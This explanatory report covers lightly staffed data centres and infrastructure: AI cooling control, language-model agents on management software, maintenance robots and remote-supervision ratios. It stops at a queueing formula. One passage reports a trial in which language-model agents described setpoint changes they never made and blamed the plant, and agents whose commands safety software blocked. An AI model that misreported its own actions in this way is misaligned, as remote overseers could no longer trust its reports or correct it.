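# Data centres and critical infrastructure run with few people on site: how they fail, how control could be lost, and what safeguards exist

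## How a site runs with almost nobody on it

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Large data centres increasingly count as critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, transport and communications whose failure would seriously harm the public. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that some governments have made this classification official. The Uptime Institute advises data-centre operators and has surveyed them annually for 16 years.

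All these systems depend on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. People used to read the gauges and turn the handles on site. Software now does much of this, and it can report to a remote operations centre, a control room from which a few people watch and command many sites or machines. A facility that normally runs with nobody present is called an unstaffed site, or "lights-out" or "dark" in industry slang. TechTarget's *The road to automation* points out that some managers use the slang for a building that never has staff, and others for one that is empty overnight and at weekends.

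### A large data centre at one in the morning

Peter Pellerzi, an engineer on Google's construction side, described the company's data centres in *The One With Data Centers*, an early 2025 episode of a Google podcast. One server hall is about the size of two American football fields, and the electrical plant, cooling plant and diesel generators stand around it. At night the offices are mostly dark, but the building's work continues at the same rate as during the day.

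The computers in a data centre need uninterrupted power. If the grid fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply keep them running while the generators start, and a transfer switch then moves the building over to generator power. The first seconds pass too quickly for staff to help. Power problems are also the most common cause of damaging outages, named as the main cause by 56% of the 85 operators who told Donnellan and colleagues about their latest one. In a separate Uptime survey of power-related outages, respondents cited the battery system in 39% of cases, the transfer switch in 34% and the generator in 28%.

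People are needed when an outage lasts. All of Chile lost power in early 2025, but Google's data centres there kept running, which Pellerzi attributes mostly to staff. Facility managers open a video call as soon as something fails, and engineers in other countries join it. In Chile, people with enough authority decided to start refuelling at once because no one knew how long the blackout would last. Google had learned from a drill how slow refuelling is. A tanker holds about 7,200 gallons and can pump at most 300 a minute, so unloading takes at least 24 minutes. The planners had not counted that time, or the time needed for hoses, wheel chocks and the queue at the security gate.

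Cooling runs continuously too, because the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. At one of Google's larger sites, the chilled water arrives through a 42-inch pipe. Controllers adjust pumps, fans and chillers to hold each setpoint, the target for a value such as water temperature. At Google, machine learning also helps run the cooling plant.

Computing needs the fewest staff. Software spreads the work over the machines and flags any with a bad disk or a dead power supply, so nobody walks the rows looking for faults, but Pellerzi says it is "still humans that are fixing things". Guards are on duty around the clock, and a few sites have added four-legged patrol robots. The remaining night job belongs to facilities engineers. According to recruitment material from Equinix (2026), a large operator that rents out space in its data centres, they watch the building management system,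 answer its alarms and look after power, backup and cooling.

### The layers between a sensor and an office

Engineers usually describe industrial control with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, applies the model to AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which it wrote with other American agencies and agencies from six other countries. The paper's examples come from industry in general, so the third column below gives data-centre equivalents.

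| Level | What sits there | In a data centre | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometers, valves, pump motors, breakers | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The small computer that sets one pump's speed | Light, pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or help keep a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The screen that shows a cooling plant and its alarms | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
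| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The long-term record of temperatures and loads | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Work orders, purchasing, customer accounts | Large language models and AI agents, often on exported data |

Suppose a sensor at level 0 shows that the water returning from the server hall is a degree too warm. A controller at level 1 compares the reading with the setpoint and speeds up a pump. The change appears on the plant's screen at level 2. Site-wide software at level 3 stores it, and after a few such events may forecast that the pump is wearing out. The business system then issues a work order. Commands travel the other way. If someone at level 3 lowers the setpoint, the controller at level 1 works towards the new value.

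How far down the levels a person or program can reach depends on permissions, the actions each is technically able to take in a system. A program that can only read the temperature record cannot open a valve, however capable it is. Permissions matter most for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools. CISA places these agents, and large language models in general, in the business levels, and narrower predictive models at levels 0 to 3.

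The separation is already less complete than it appears in the table. CISA notes that some control devices now have built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work, so a model running beside the pump can still depend on a supplier's servers.

Many sites also have a safety system, separate from the normal controller, that forces a process into a safe state whatever that controller does. Equipment in a safe state does no harm if nobody intervenes. A breaker that opens by itself when the current is too high works on this principle. In a data centre, cutting the power protects the building but also stops every service that runs in it.

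### Four steps of automation

A program's level does not settle how much it may do without a person. A scale of four steps covers that:

1. The system advises. A person reads the recommendation and acts, or doesn't.
2. The system acts after approval. It prepares a change and waits for someone to accept it.
3. The system acts unless vetoed. It announces a change and makes it after a set time if nobody objects.
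4. The system acts alone. People find out afterwards, if they look.

The steps apply to individual functions, so a building can switch to its generators at step four, as it must, while its maintenance software stays at step one. Step four does not require AI, since transfer switches acted alone long before AI models ran chillers. The middle steps depend on somebody paying attention. If one operator is watching twenty sites at night and has five minutes to veto a change, step three is in practice step four. The same is true of step two if the operator approves every request unread. Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, would do physical harm most directly at the upper steps, because a system that acts alone already has permission to operate equipment.

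Data centre operators are more willing to let AI analyse data than control equipment. In spring 2026, Donnellan and colleagues asked 613 operators which decisions they would leave to a properly trained AI system. Of these, 71% would trust it to analyse sensor data and alarms, and 65% to predict maintenance needs. Only 31% would let it set values such as cooling setpoints, even within fixed limits, down from 35% a year earlier. Just 16% would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment, up from 14%. The question did not specify the kind of AI or whether it would need approval before acting, so the answers show which tasks operators would trust to AI more than how much independence they would give it. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the caution to reports of AI errors elsewhere in business, and add that few operators have tried AI tools made for data centres.

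### From HP's plan to the present

The idea of running data centres with almost nobody on site is about twenty years old. In March 2006 Randall Mott, the chief information officer of Hewlett-Packard, described a plan to cut the company's data centres from about 85 to six and supervise them remotely (Data Center Knowledge, *HP Foresees 'Lights Out' Data Centers*, 2006). Mott told Computerwoche that the only people inside would be security staff, since the computing work could be done anywhere in the world. The aim was to save money, and Computerwoche reported a target of cutting IT spending from about 4% of revenue to 1.5%. Other IT managers at the conference where Mott spoke mostly accepted the idea and argued about whether the tools were ready.

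HP's consolidated data centres still had staff about ten years later, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Up the Lights Out Data Center*, but each administrator looked after 200 servers, up from 15.

AOL went further on a smaller scale, running a site with no employees or contractors stationed there (Miller 2011, *AOL Launches New 'Lights Out' Data Center*). When a machine failed, AOL's software moved the work to another data centre, and the broken equipment was left until a scheduled visit. AOL had first tested the method for three months in staffed buildings. Data Center Frontier later found no sign that the site had been more than a pilot.

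By the mid-2010s, EdgeConneX, which builds small regional data centres, ran 20 of its 24 sites without staff. Each drew 2 to 4 megawatts and covered about 10,000 square feet. One control centre in Santa Clara, California, ran them all and could operate their generators and battery systems remotely, while a contractor kept technicians on call in all 50 states. The sites used biometric locks, PINs, keycards and cameras instead of guards. Data Center Frontier's *EdgeConneX Ready for the Next Phase of Edge Computing* reports that the company's software read more than 500,000 sensors every 15 milliseconds. Using a single operating system for every site is economical, but it also creates the conditions for a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several machines, sites or safeguards at once.

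AOL and EdgeConneX could leave their buildings empty partly because no single building mattered much. AOL moved work elsewhere when something broke, and the EdgeConneX sites mainly held local copies of video from services such as Netflix and YouTube. In a more extreme trial, Microsoft kept 12 racks of servers in a sealed vessel on the seabed off Scotland for 25 months. TechTarget reports good results, but Microsoft ended the project because nobody could upgrade or repair the machines without raising the vessel.

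Large sites have settled for thin staffing. An older Uptime Institute article describes on-call technicians who cover several data centres instead of being assigned to one. *Some cloud experts say lights-out data centers are a bright idea* (Monsanto, 2025) quotes an expert who thinks leaving a data centre unattended day and night "could be very dangerous".

### How many people remain

Estimates of the number of staff at a single site vary, but all are small relative to the cost of the building. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, cites an analysis by Data Centre Geeks that found AI data centres typically employ between 15 and 300 people, with one lasting job for every US$33 million invested in a large, efficient site. The US Chamber of Commerce, cited by Fortune (2026), says a typical data centre supports fewer than 200 local jobs. The best official figure comes from JLARC,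 the audit commission of Virginia's legislature. It found about 50 full-time workers at a typical 250,000-square-foot building, roughly half of them contractors, according to a summary by the recruitment firm Classet.

A data centre with 50 employees has far fewer in the building at any one time. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes at least four people working ordinary hours. If the 50 employees in JLARC's figure shared the shifts equally, about a dozen would be there at one in the morning. The actual number is probably lower, since planned maintenance mostly happens by day.

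Planned investment in Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has grown faster than the number of permanent jobs expected there. Louisiana Economic Development's first announcement, *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana* (December 2024), gave an investment of $10 billion and at least 500 direct jobs. The Energy Mag's *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center to 5 GW* (July 2026) reported that planned capacity had risen from about 2 gigawatts to 5. The state's current figures, in Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, are more than $50 billion, 7,500 construction workers at the peak and about 1,000 operational jobs. Investment per permanent job has therefore risen from about $20 million to about $50 million.

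That is a small staff even by the industry's standards. The Data Centre Geeks ratio would give Hyperion about 1,500 staff, and JLARC's ratio of staff to floor space would give about 2,000 for its nearly 10 million square feet. *Artificial Jobs*, by Food & Water Watch, a campaign group critical of the industry, estimates that as few as 23,000 people held permanent data-centre jobs in the United States in 2024. Even that low estimate works out at about 1.5 workers per megawatt of the national capacity the group uses, while Hyperion would have one for every five megawatts. Some of the difference must come from scale, because a campus can share its guards and control rooms among many buildings.

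Other developers promise more. A new Queensland site would have about 700 jobs by Information Age's benchmark, but its backers forecast 1,400. The Abilene campus in Texas, which OpenAI is to use, was expected to need about 100 full-time workers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that eWeek's *WSJ Debunks AI Data Centers Jobs Myth* summarises. Oracle (2026), which is developing the campus, expects to hire nearly 8,000 people across Michigan, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin. The two figures are not comparable, because Oracle's covers several campuses and many jobs besides technicians. Like Hyperion's 1,000, Oracle's figure is a forecast that nobody can check until the sites are fully running.

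### Why operators want fewer people

Donnellan and colleagues found that 53% of operators struggled to find qualified candidates in 2026, up from 46% the year before. Electrical skills were among the scarcest, with 38% of operators reporting a gap, and 28% of operators had lost staff to competitors. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that Meta has responded to worries about its trials of maintenance robots by citing the shortage and saying that it needs more workers, not fewer.

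Cost has been a motive since HP's plan, and AOL said explicitly that it no longer wanted to pay people to wait for something to go wrong. The same reasoning applies to guards. A guard costs around $150,000 a year, according to Jacobs in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, while a patrol robot has a one-off cost of $165,000 to $300,000. Wages are still a small expense at a site like Hyperion. Even at the guard's rate, 1,000 staff would cost $150 million a year on an investment of $50 billion, so a smaller crew there would save little compared with the cost of an idle hall.

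Speed is a better reason to automate at that size. Pellerzi says a person who had to adjust the cooling controls every two minutes would lose their mind, and could not allow for the weather two hours ahead as the software does.

The financial case for running without staff is simpler at small, remote sites. EdgeConneX explained in Edge Infrastructure Review that smaller facilities can support fewer staff, and some can support none. Data Center Frontier's *Will Robots Usher in the Lights-Out Data Center?* predicts hundreds or thousands of such sites, most of which will have to run with nobody there.

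TechTarget reports, however, that boards and insurers, who would pay for an accident, are uneasy about a building where automation might shut everything down with no one present to confirm the decision. CISA says that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills for manual fallback, the proven ability of people to run or restore a system without its automation. The economist Julie Toth told Information Age that she expects some human supervision always to remain because diesel for the generators is stored on site.

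## AI that controls cooling and power equipment

Cooling suits automatic control because the decisions are frequent, electricity use is easy to measure and most changes take effect within minutes. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail an AI system that controlled cooling at two large facilities. A team from Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and Trane, which supplies building management systems, built the program, BCOOLER. It used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trying actions and measuring the results.

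### One five-minute cycle

BCOOLER controlled chiller plants, which supply buildings with cold water. A chiller works like a large refrigerator, moving heat from the building's water into a second loop of water. Cooling towers outside then shed that heat by evaporation. A tower that runs harder uses more electricity but sends colder water back to the chiller, which then needs less. The best balance changes with the weather and how much cooling the building needs, and conventional control software uses fixed rules that only roughly match it.

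Every five minutes, the program read 50 of the 176 available sensor values, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were running. It had one minute to turn them into a decision.

The program first generated up to 100,000 candidates, each a full set of 12 commands, including the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps and towers to run. Most were close to the current settings, and it left out any that broke one of 59 rules about permitted commands. At one facility, for instance, a chiller's target water temperature had to be between 40 and 52°F.

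Ten neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, then predicted the effect of each candidate over the next 15 minutes. They estimated the plant's average power use, and how close the readings would come to 24 further limits on things like water temperature. Choosing among the candidates is an optimisation problem. With one temperature limit and one pressure limit, it is:

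> Choose *a* to minimise E(*s*, *a*)
>
> subject to L ≤ *a* ≤ H, T(*s*, *a*) ≤ Tₘₐₓ and P(*s*, *a*) ≥ Pₘᵢₙ

Here *s* is the latest set of sensor readings and *a* is a candidate set of commands. E is the average power the networks predict the plant would use. L and H are the lowest and highest values allowed for each command. T is the highest water temperature predicted over the next 15 minutes, and Tₘₐₓ is its limit, which in one case was 45°F (about 7°C). P is the lowest predicted pressure in the pipes, and Pₘᵢₙ is the lowest the plant can accept. The program can guarantee that its commands stay between L and H because it writes them itself, but it can only predict whether the water will stay below Tₘₐₓ.

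Luo and colleagues therefore added a margin for uncertainty. The ten networks started from different random values, so their predictions differed most where the data were thin. The program added the spread of these predictions to the predicted power and temperature. A candidate with a predicted temperature of 44.5°F and a spread of 0.7°F would therefore fail a 45°F limit. In 5% of cycles, or about 14 times a day, the program did the opposite and favoured promising candidates with uncertain results, to gather new data.

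The chosen commands went to the building management system, which ran its own safety checks and could alter them. The local controllers then moved the chillers and pumps towards the new setpoints. Five minutes later, the next readings started another cycle and were added to the training data. The team retrained the networks every day. Handwritten rules still decided how many chillers to run. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so that decision required looking much further ahead than 15 minutes.

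### From advice to direct control at Google

BCOOLER grew out of DeepMind's work on Google's own data centres. The first version only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommendations would stay within operating limits.

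In tests at a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% and PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, by 15%. Donnellan and colleagues put the industry's average PUE at 1.52 in 2026, and a 15% cut in overhead would bring that to about 1.44. But Evans and Gao published only a chart of one typical day at one site, so their figures are a poor guide to savings at other sites.

The staff who received the advice told DeepMind that they had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. They asked for automation, and in 2018 DeepMind and Google let the software send commands directly to the plant. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the algorithm was managing cooling at several data centres "all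 by itself". Staff supervised it and could switch it off.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safety measures. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, and the cloud software and the local control system each check the rest against separate sets of limits. Continuous monitoring checks for breaches. If one occurs, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, with a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant contact, conventional rules remain available as a backup, and a human override takes precedence over any AI command.

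Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao had limited the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for more safety, and planned to widen it. The baseline was the plant's own past performance, so these savings could partly reflect weather or other improvements.

There is some dispute about whether Google's system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind, come close to providing one when they call their core reinforcement learning algorithm "similar to the one used" in Google's data centres.

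### The trial in two buildings

The 2022 paper used a stronger comparison. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for about three months at each site. The team discarded data from the two hours after each handover, so that one controller's settings would not affect the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER saved about 9% of the plant's energy at one site and 13% at the other. The *Survey* identifies the first site as a university campus and the second as a building with shops, homes and a clinic.

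Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so they were harder to beat than those of an ordinary plant. BCOOLER stayed within the measured limits about as often as the rules did, though both sometimes went outside them. Its advantage shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines were near full capacity and there were fewer options to choose from.

The rules ran each plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no command. The development team or Trane could also turn it off if they disliked its choices, and Trane then had to flip the switch by hand to turn it back on.

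Luo and colleagues do not report how often any of this happened. The trial therefore provides better evidence of the savings than of the supervision they required, which matters more for a site with few staff. The supervision appears to have been heavy. The team regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those the rules would have made. In some cycles the limits conflicted so badly that no candidate satisfied them all, and engineers had to work out with Trane which limits to relax. The facility managers had never before had to write down everything they wanted the plant to avoid.

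### What operators and vendors run now

Cooling is still a leading use of AI in data centres. Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), a survey of companies that sell data-centre equipment and services, found that 37% offered AI features, 25% were developing them, and 38% had no plans for AI, with low customer demand among the main reasons. The most common areas were cooling optimisation and energy management, at 40% each, followed by building management systems at 39%.

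It is much harder to find out how well these products work. Donnellan and colleagues report that large software suppliers are adding language models to their management tools and that cooling manufacturers are adding machine learning. But the few operators with experience of such tools keep their results private for competitive reasons. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that research papers rarely connect the accuracy of a model's predictions to the energy it saves in practice.

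*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a deployed system that TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, developed with the Vector Institute, an AI research centre, to control cooling at its network sites. Cooling telecoms equipment uses about 40% of the energy at those sites.

A system like BCOOLER has fewer uses in power equipment. Batteries and transfer switches have to respond long before a five-minute cycle ends, and fixed rules work well for such fast responses. Machines that run continuously are better candidates. The same review lists a gas turbine controller that Siemens Energy developed in 2019 with DEWA, Dubai's electricity and water utility, using a digital twin (a software model of the physical machine). Such controllers would matter more to data centres if more data centres generated their own power.

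Better figures are available for a gas plant than for most data centres. At Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, AI controls the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The unit uses steam and amine, a liquid that absorbs those gases. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), early results showed that amine and steam use fell by 10–15%, electricity use fell by about 5%, and operators intervened manually far less often. The figures come from the companies, which were still evaluating the system.

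Yokogawa, the control-system supplier, trained the Fadhili controllers on a simulator, an advantage the BCOOLER team did not have. Yokogawa then introduced the controllers in stages. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant's existing safety functions stayed intact.

Data-centre operators remain wary of going that far. Most of those in the 2026 Uptime survey would not let AI adjust setpoints, and 9% would not let it make any of the listed decisions, up from 6% in 2025. Yet 52% named greater efficiency as a benefit of AI, the most common choice. These views are hard to reconcile, given that Google's staff found advice alone too laborious to follow. Only 40% expected AI to reduce human error, down 11 percentage points in a year. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) also raises a concern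 about how AI tools will affect staff performance.

### Language models at the controls

The controllers described so far each learned to run one plant, using that plant's data or a simulator. A language model can read manuals and screens from the start, so it is quicker to set up and can work with software that has no special connection for AI.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfraMind*, tested an AI agent on data-centre infrastructure management software, which puts a site's power, cooling, computers and security on one set of screens. The agent, also called InfraMind, looks at the screen and clicks, as a person would. It first practises on a copy of the software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose state can be saved and restored. It clicks each control, records what changed and restores the saved state before trying the next one. It also rehearses typical tasks and stores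 the sequences that work.

The researchers wrote ten tasks for each of two products, the open-source OpenDCIM and Schneider Electric's EcoStruxure IT. The tasks ranged from checking for alerts to adding or deleting servers in a rack. Every agent tried each task three times, and a run of more than 20 steps counted as a failure.

| Agent | Success on OpenDCIM | Success on EcoStruxure IT |
|---|---|---|
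| InfraMind, larger model | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| InfraMind, smaller model | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Agent S2 | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| OmniTool | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 43.3% | 20.0% |

The best version of InfraMind failed in 5 of 30 runs on one product and 7 of 30 on the other. Most of its lead over rival agents came from practice. Without the practice and the stored plans, the larger model's success rate on OpenDCIM fell to 36.7%. The rival agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now well out of date, so current agents would probably score higher. The success rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that got lost in the menus from one that deleted the wrong server.

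InfraMind has three safeguards against the second kind of failure. It skips controls that resemble entries on a blacklist, prompts an operator to confirm hazardous actions, and uses a language model to assess whether an instruction is risky. The confirmation step works only if someone is watching the screen and judges the action correctly.

Checks on the form of a command catch few bad decisions. *ThermoLLM* (2026) tests a language model that chooses heating and cooling setpoints for buildings. A fallback controller takes over if the model's output has the wrong format or contains an invalid setpoint, which happened about 0.07% of the time. Conditions were still outside the comfort limit about 9% of the time, so nearly all of these violations must have come from commands that passed the check.

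Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, gave language models control of real equipment. Their test plant in South Korea keeps a chamber very dry, as some industrial processes require. In each of 14 runs, an agent had to bring the chamber's temperature or humidity into a target range. It could change only one setpoint and had to discover which one from the commands that the safety software blocked. The agents reached the target in 12 runs.

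The agents sent 61 commands to the safety software, which blocked 25. Fifteen of the blocked commands were for setpoints the agent had no permission to change, most often the chilled water temperature. Nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Blocked commands are unsurprising because the agents had to find the limits by trial, but Joo and Kim point out that the plant's documentation led the agents towards other equipment, since it advises adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air.

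The agents' reports were also unreliable, which is more worrying for anyone supervising from a distance. In at least four runs, agents described setpoint changes they had never made. One agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, and for four of these it gave a value it claimed to have read back from the plant. Twice it found the setpoint unchanged and blamed the plant. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, made unsupported claims at rates between 24% and 68% depending on the run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the plant before every response, had rates between 4% and 19%. A remote operator would have to compare the agent's account with the control system's log, which recorded every command in this experiment.

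### How learned control fails

Many faults begin with the sensors. Before the trial, Luo and colleagues found missing data, impossible values, sudden jumps and sensors stuck on one reading. Some sensors used different units from the limits set for their readings. Automatic checks caught many of these faults during live control, but others were noticed only when engineers watched closely or after control had reverted to the rules. At Joo and Kim's plant, a humidity reading stuck at 0% set off a chain of equipment shutdowns.

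A stuck sensor is especially dangerous when its reading looks normal, because every check that uses it will pass. A second layer of checks helps only if it uses other information, which is one reason to have an independent safety system with its own sensors. In a survey by Donnellan and colleagues, more than 90% of operators were very or mostly confident in their operational data, although many admit privately that they do not trust it. Operators' confidence is no substitute for testing the data, which is how the BCOOLER team found faults.

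A model can become less accurate when the plant changes, even if its sensor readings are correct. This is called model drift. Scale and dirt build up in heat exchangers over months or years and make chillers less efficient, until cleaning restores their efficiency at once. Sensors slowly lose their calibration, and their readings jump when someone corrects them. Even with daily retraining, old conditions can dominate the training data for some time after a sudden change, because one day of five-minute readings adds only 288 examples, about 3% of a month's data.

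Even a large set of operating records can be poor training data if the commands in it rarely vary. The rule-based controller at Luo and colleagues' sites had given almost the same commands for months. Neural networks trained on its records predicted energy use well from the weather and the load, but their predictions barely moved when the commands changed, so they were useless for choosing a command. The team found the fault by altering one command at a time, such as a chiller's target temperature by half a degree, and checking the predicted change against what engineers expected. They corrected it partly by discarding the rule-based records, although these outnumbered BCOOLER's own by about ten to one.

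The same weakness applies to conditions that have not occurred yet. Ten networks trained on the same data may all be wrong about a record heatwave, and their predictions may still agree. Luo and colleagues ran their trials between the hottest and coldest parts of the year and argued that the varied weather made the results more general. They also noted that cooling demand was steadier in a Google data centre than in a commercial building. Demand may be becoming less steady, since Donnellan and colleagues report that the chips used for AI make workloads more volatile.

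Some of the savings come from running nearer the limits. At one facility, the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water that the shared sensor measured at 43°F. BCOOLER raised the setpoint to 47°F, which brought the shared sensor's reading to exactly the 45°F limit. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements the system discovered. Warmer water saves energy, but staying within the limit depends on the shared sensor being accurate. If it was reading 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F and the breach didn't appear in the data. If a technician had recalibrated the chillers' sensors, the same 47°F setpoint could have pushed the supply over the limit until the model adjusted.

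The two degrees were also a small reserve, because colder water gives staff slightly longer to respond if a chiller stops. Nobody had planned this reserve or written it down as a limit, so the optimisation treated it as waste. An operator who wants to keep such a reserve must set it as a constraint and accept a higher electricity bill, as Gamble and Gao did when they kept Google's system to a narrow range.

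## Robots and remotely supervised machines in place of workers

Control software can change a setpoint or move work away from a broken server, but it cannot plug in a cable. Technicians in a data hall still swap network cables by hand and switch frozen machines off and on again. They also reseat parts, which means pulling out a component such as a memory module and pushing it back in so that its contacts meet properly. They inspect equipment in person when its data do not explain what is wrong.

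### Meta's trials

Meta is testing robots on all of these jobs, according to an August 2026 report in WIRED. The technology news site tbreak and Assodigitale's *Meta testa robot per automatizzare le attività nei suoi data center* (2026) give the most detailed summaries of the report. Much of the account relies on people who spoke to WIRED, because Meta did not comment on the specific trials.

| Job | Machine and site | Status in August 2026 |
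|---|---|---|
| Swapping network cables | Two two-armed robots from Watney Robotics at Altoona, Iowa | On trial since June 2025 |
| Reseating parts | ABB machines at the Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio | On trial |
| Cycling a server's power | A Kinova Gen3 robotic arm | On trial |
| Pressing a power button | A finger-like rod that an operator triggers remotely | In use at some sites |
| Moving server racks | A self-driving tugger at several sites, including ones in Iowa and Virginia | In use |
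| Checking stock and faults | A wheeled robot that reads barcodes, also at several sites | In use for stock, on trial for faults |

The machines that work without close supervision do the simplest jobs. The finger-like rod presses the button on a Mac Mini or similar device when a person tells it to, and the worst it can do is restart one machine at the wrong moment. A robot that swaps cables has to find the right socket among many, and a mistake could disconnect a working server. Assodigitale notes that earlier robots were expensive and poor at delicate work, and that trials elsewhere in the industry showed a risk of damage to servers.

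People still supervise the robots being trialled. Techstrong IT reports that the machines can be slower than technicians and have to stop to recharge. The wheeled robot's camera sees only in greyscale, so it can read barcodes but can't tell a red warning light from a green one, and people still do some of the checks. A colour camera would presumably solve that, but speed and dexterity are harder to improve. None of these accounts gives a success rate for swapping cables or reseating parts.

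One person who spoke to WIRED estimated that the cable robot, if it succeeded, could take over up to 80% of some people's work. TechRadar's headline used that figure as the share of human workload that the robot arms could replace, but it is a guess about certain jobs, not about Meta's data-centre workforce as a whole. Eric Xu, who manages robotics at Meta, has described robots in data centres as a long-term goal that needs more research and collaboration.

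Two workers told WIRED that they also expect Meta's AI software to change the jobs that remain, letting the company hire less skilled people on site and move some roles to central offices. One described the people Meta wants as "smart hands", able to follow an AI's instructions and little more. If they are right, staff at these sites would be less able to take over manually when automation fails. Paul Golding of the chipmaker Analog Devices says customers want humanoid robots partly because a data centre could then run hotter and in the dark. If the robots at such a site failed, technicians could not easily go in and take over.

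Patrol robots are further along commercially. Boston Dynamics' Spot walks a site on its own, streams video around the clock and alerts people to security threats. Merry Frayne of Boston Dynamics, quoted by Fortune (2026), described a "huge, huge uptick in interest from data centers" over the previous year. This is evidence of demand, though from the seller, and it does not show how many intruders or faults the robots catch or how many false alarms they raise.

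### How many machines one person can supervise

A robot that someone must watch all the time can do a technician's physical work, but it saves no staff time. Robots save time only when one person can look after several of them. One person can look after at most four machines if each needs attention for a quarter of its working time, and at most 200 if each needs it for 0.5%.

Robots took over some of the work in warehouses and ports earlier than in data halls, because the work is repetitive and people can be kept out of the area. In many large warehouses, wheeled robots carry shelves or bins to workers who pick out the goods. At automated container terminals, cranes stack containers by themselves, and operators in a control room take over for difficult moves such as lowering a container onto a lorry. When a machine gets stuck, the software can hold the others back until someone deals with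 it. The delay costs money, but the stuck machine is fenced off from people.

Driverless vehicles operate outside fenced sites, and they provide the best public figures on remote supervision because regulators and a US senator have demanded them. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though the ratio on the road is lower because some vehicles are always charging or under repair. By June the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000, the number of vehicles recalled according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). If the number of agents had stayed at 70, there would have been about 57 vehicles per agent.

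Waymo's remote agents respond to requests from its cars rather than watching them. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around, it sends a request to a shared pool of agents, and software assigns it to a free agent with the right training. The agent gives advice, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. The car keeps driving itself during this time, can reject the advice, and resolves most requests before an agent answers. About half the agents work in the Philippines. A smaller team, all in the United States, handles collisions and contact with the emergency services.

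Other companies give their remote staff different powers. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks, and that a truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request goes unanswered. Tesla's staff monitor a queue of help requests and can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the company's letter, which was published with Interiano's. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

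All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles request remote help, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo's other figures still allow an upper estimate of the help per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride could use less than two minutes of agent time even if the agents never paused.

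Markey's office cites a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. The car's own check did not catch the mistake, which counts against companies' claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

### Remote supervision as a queue

Sharing supervisors among many machines turns supervision into a queue, like the one at a telephone call centre. The average number of busy supervisors is:

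> *a* = *N* × *r* × *s*

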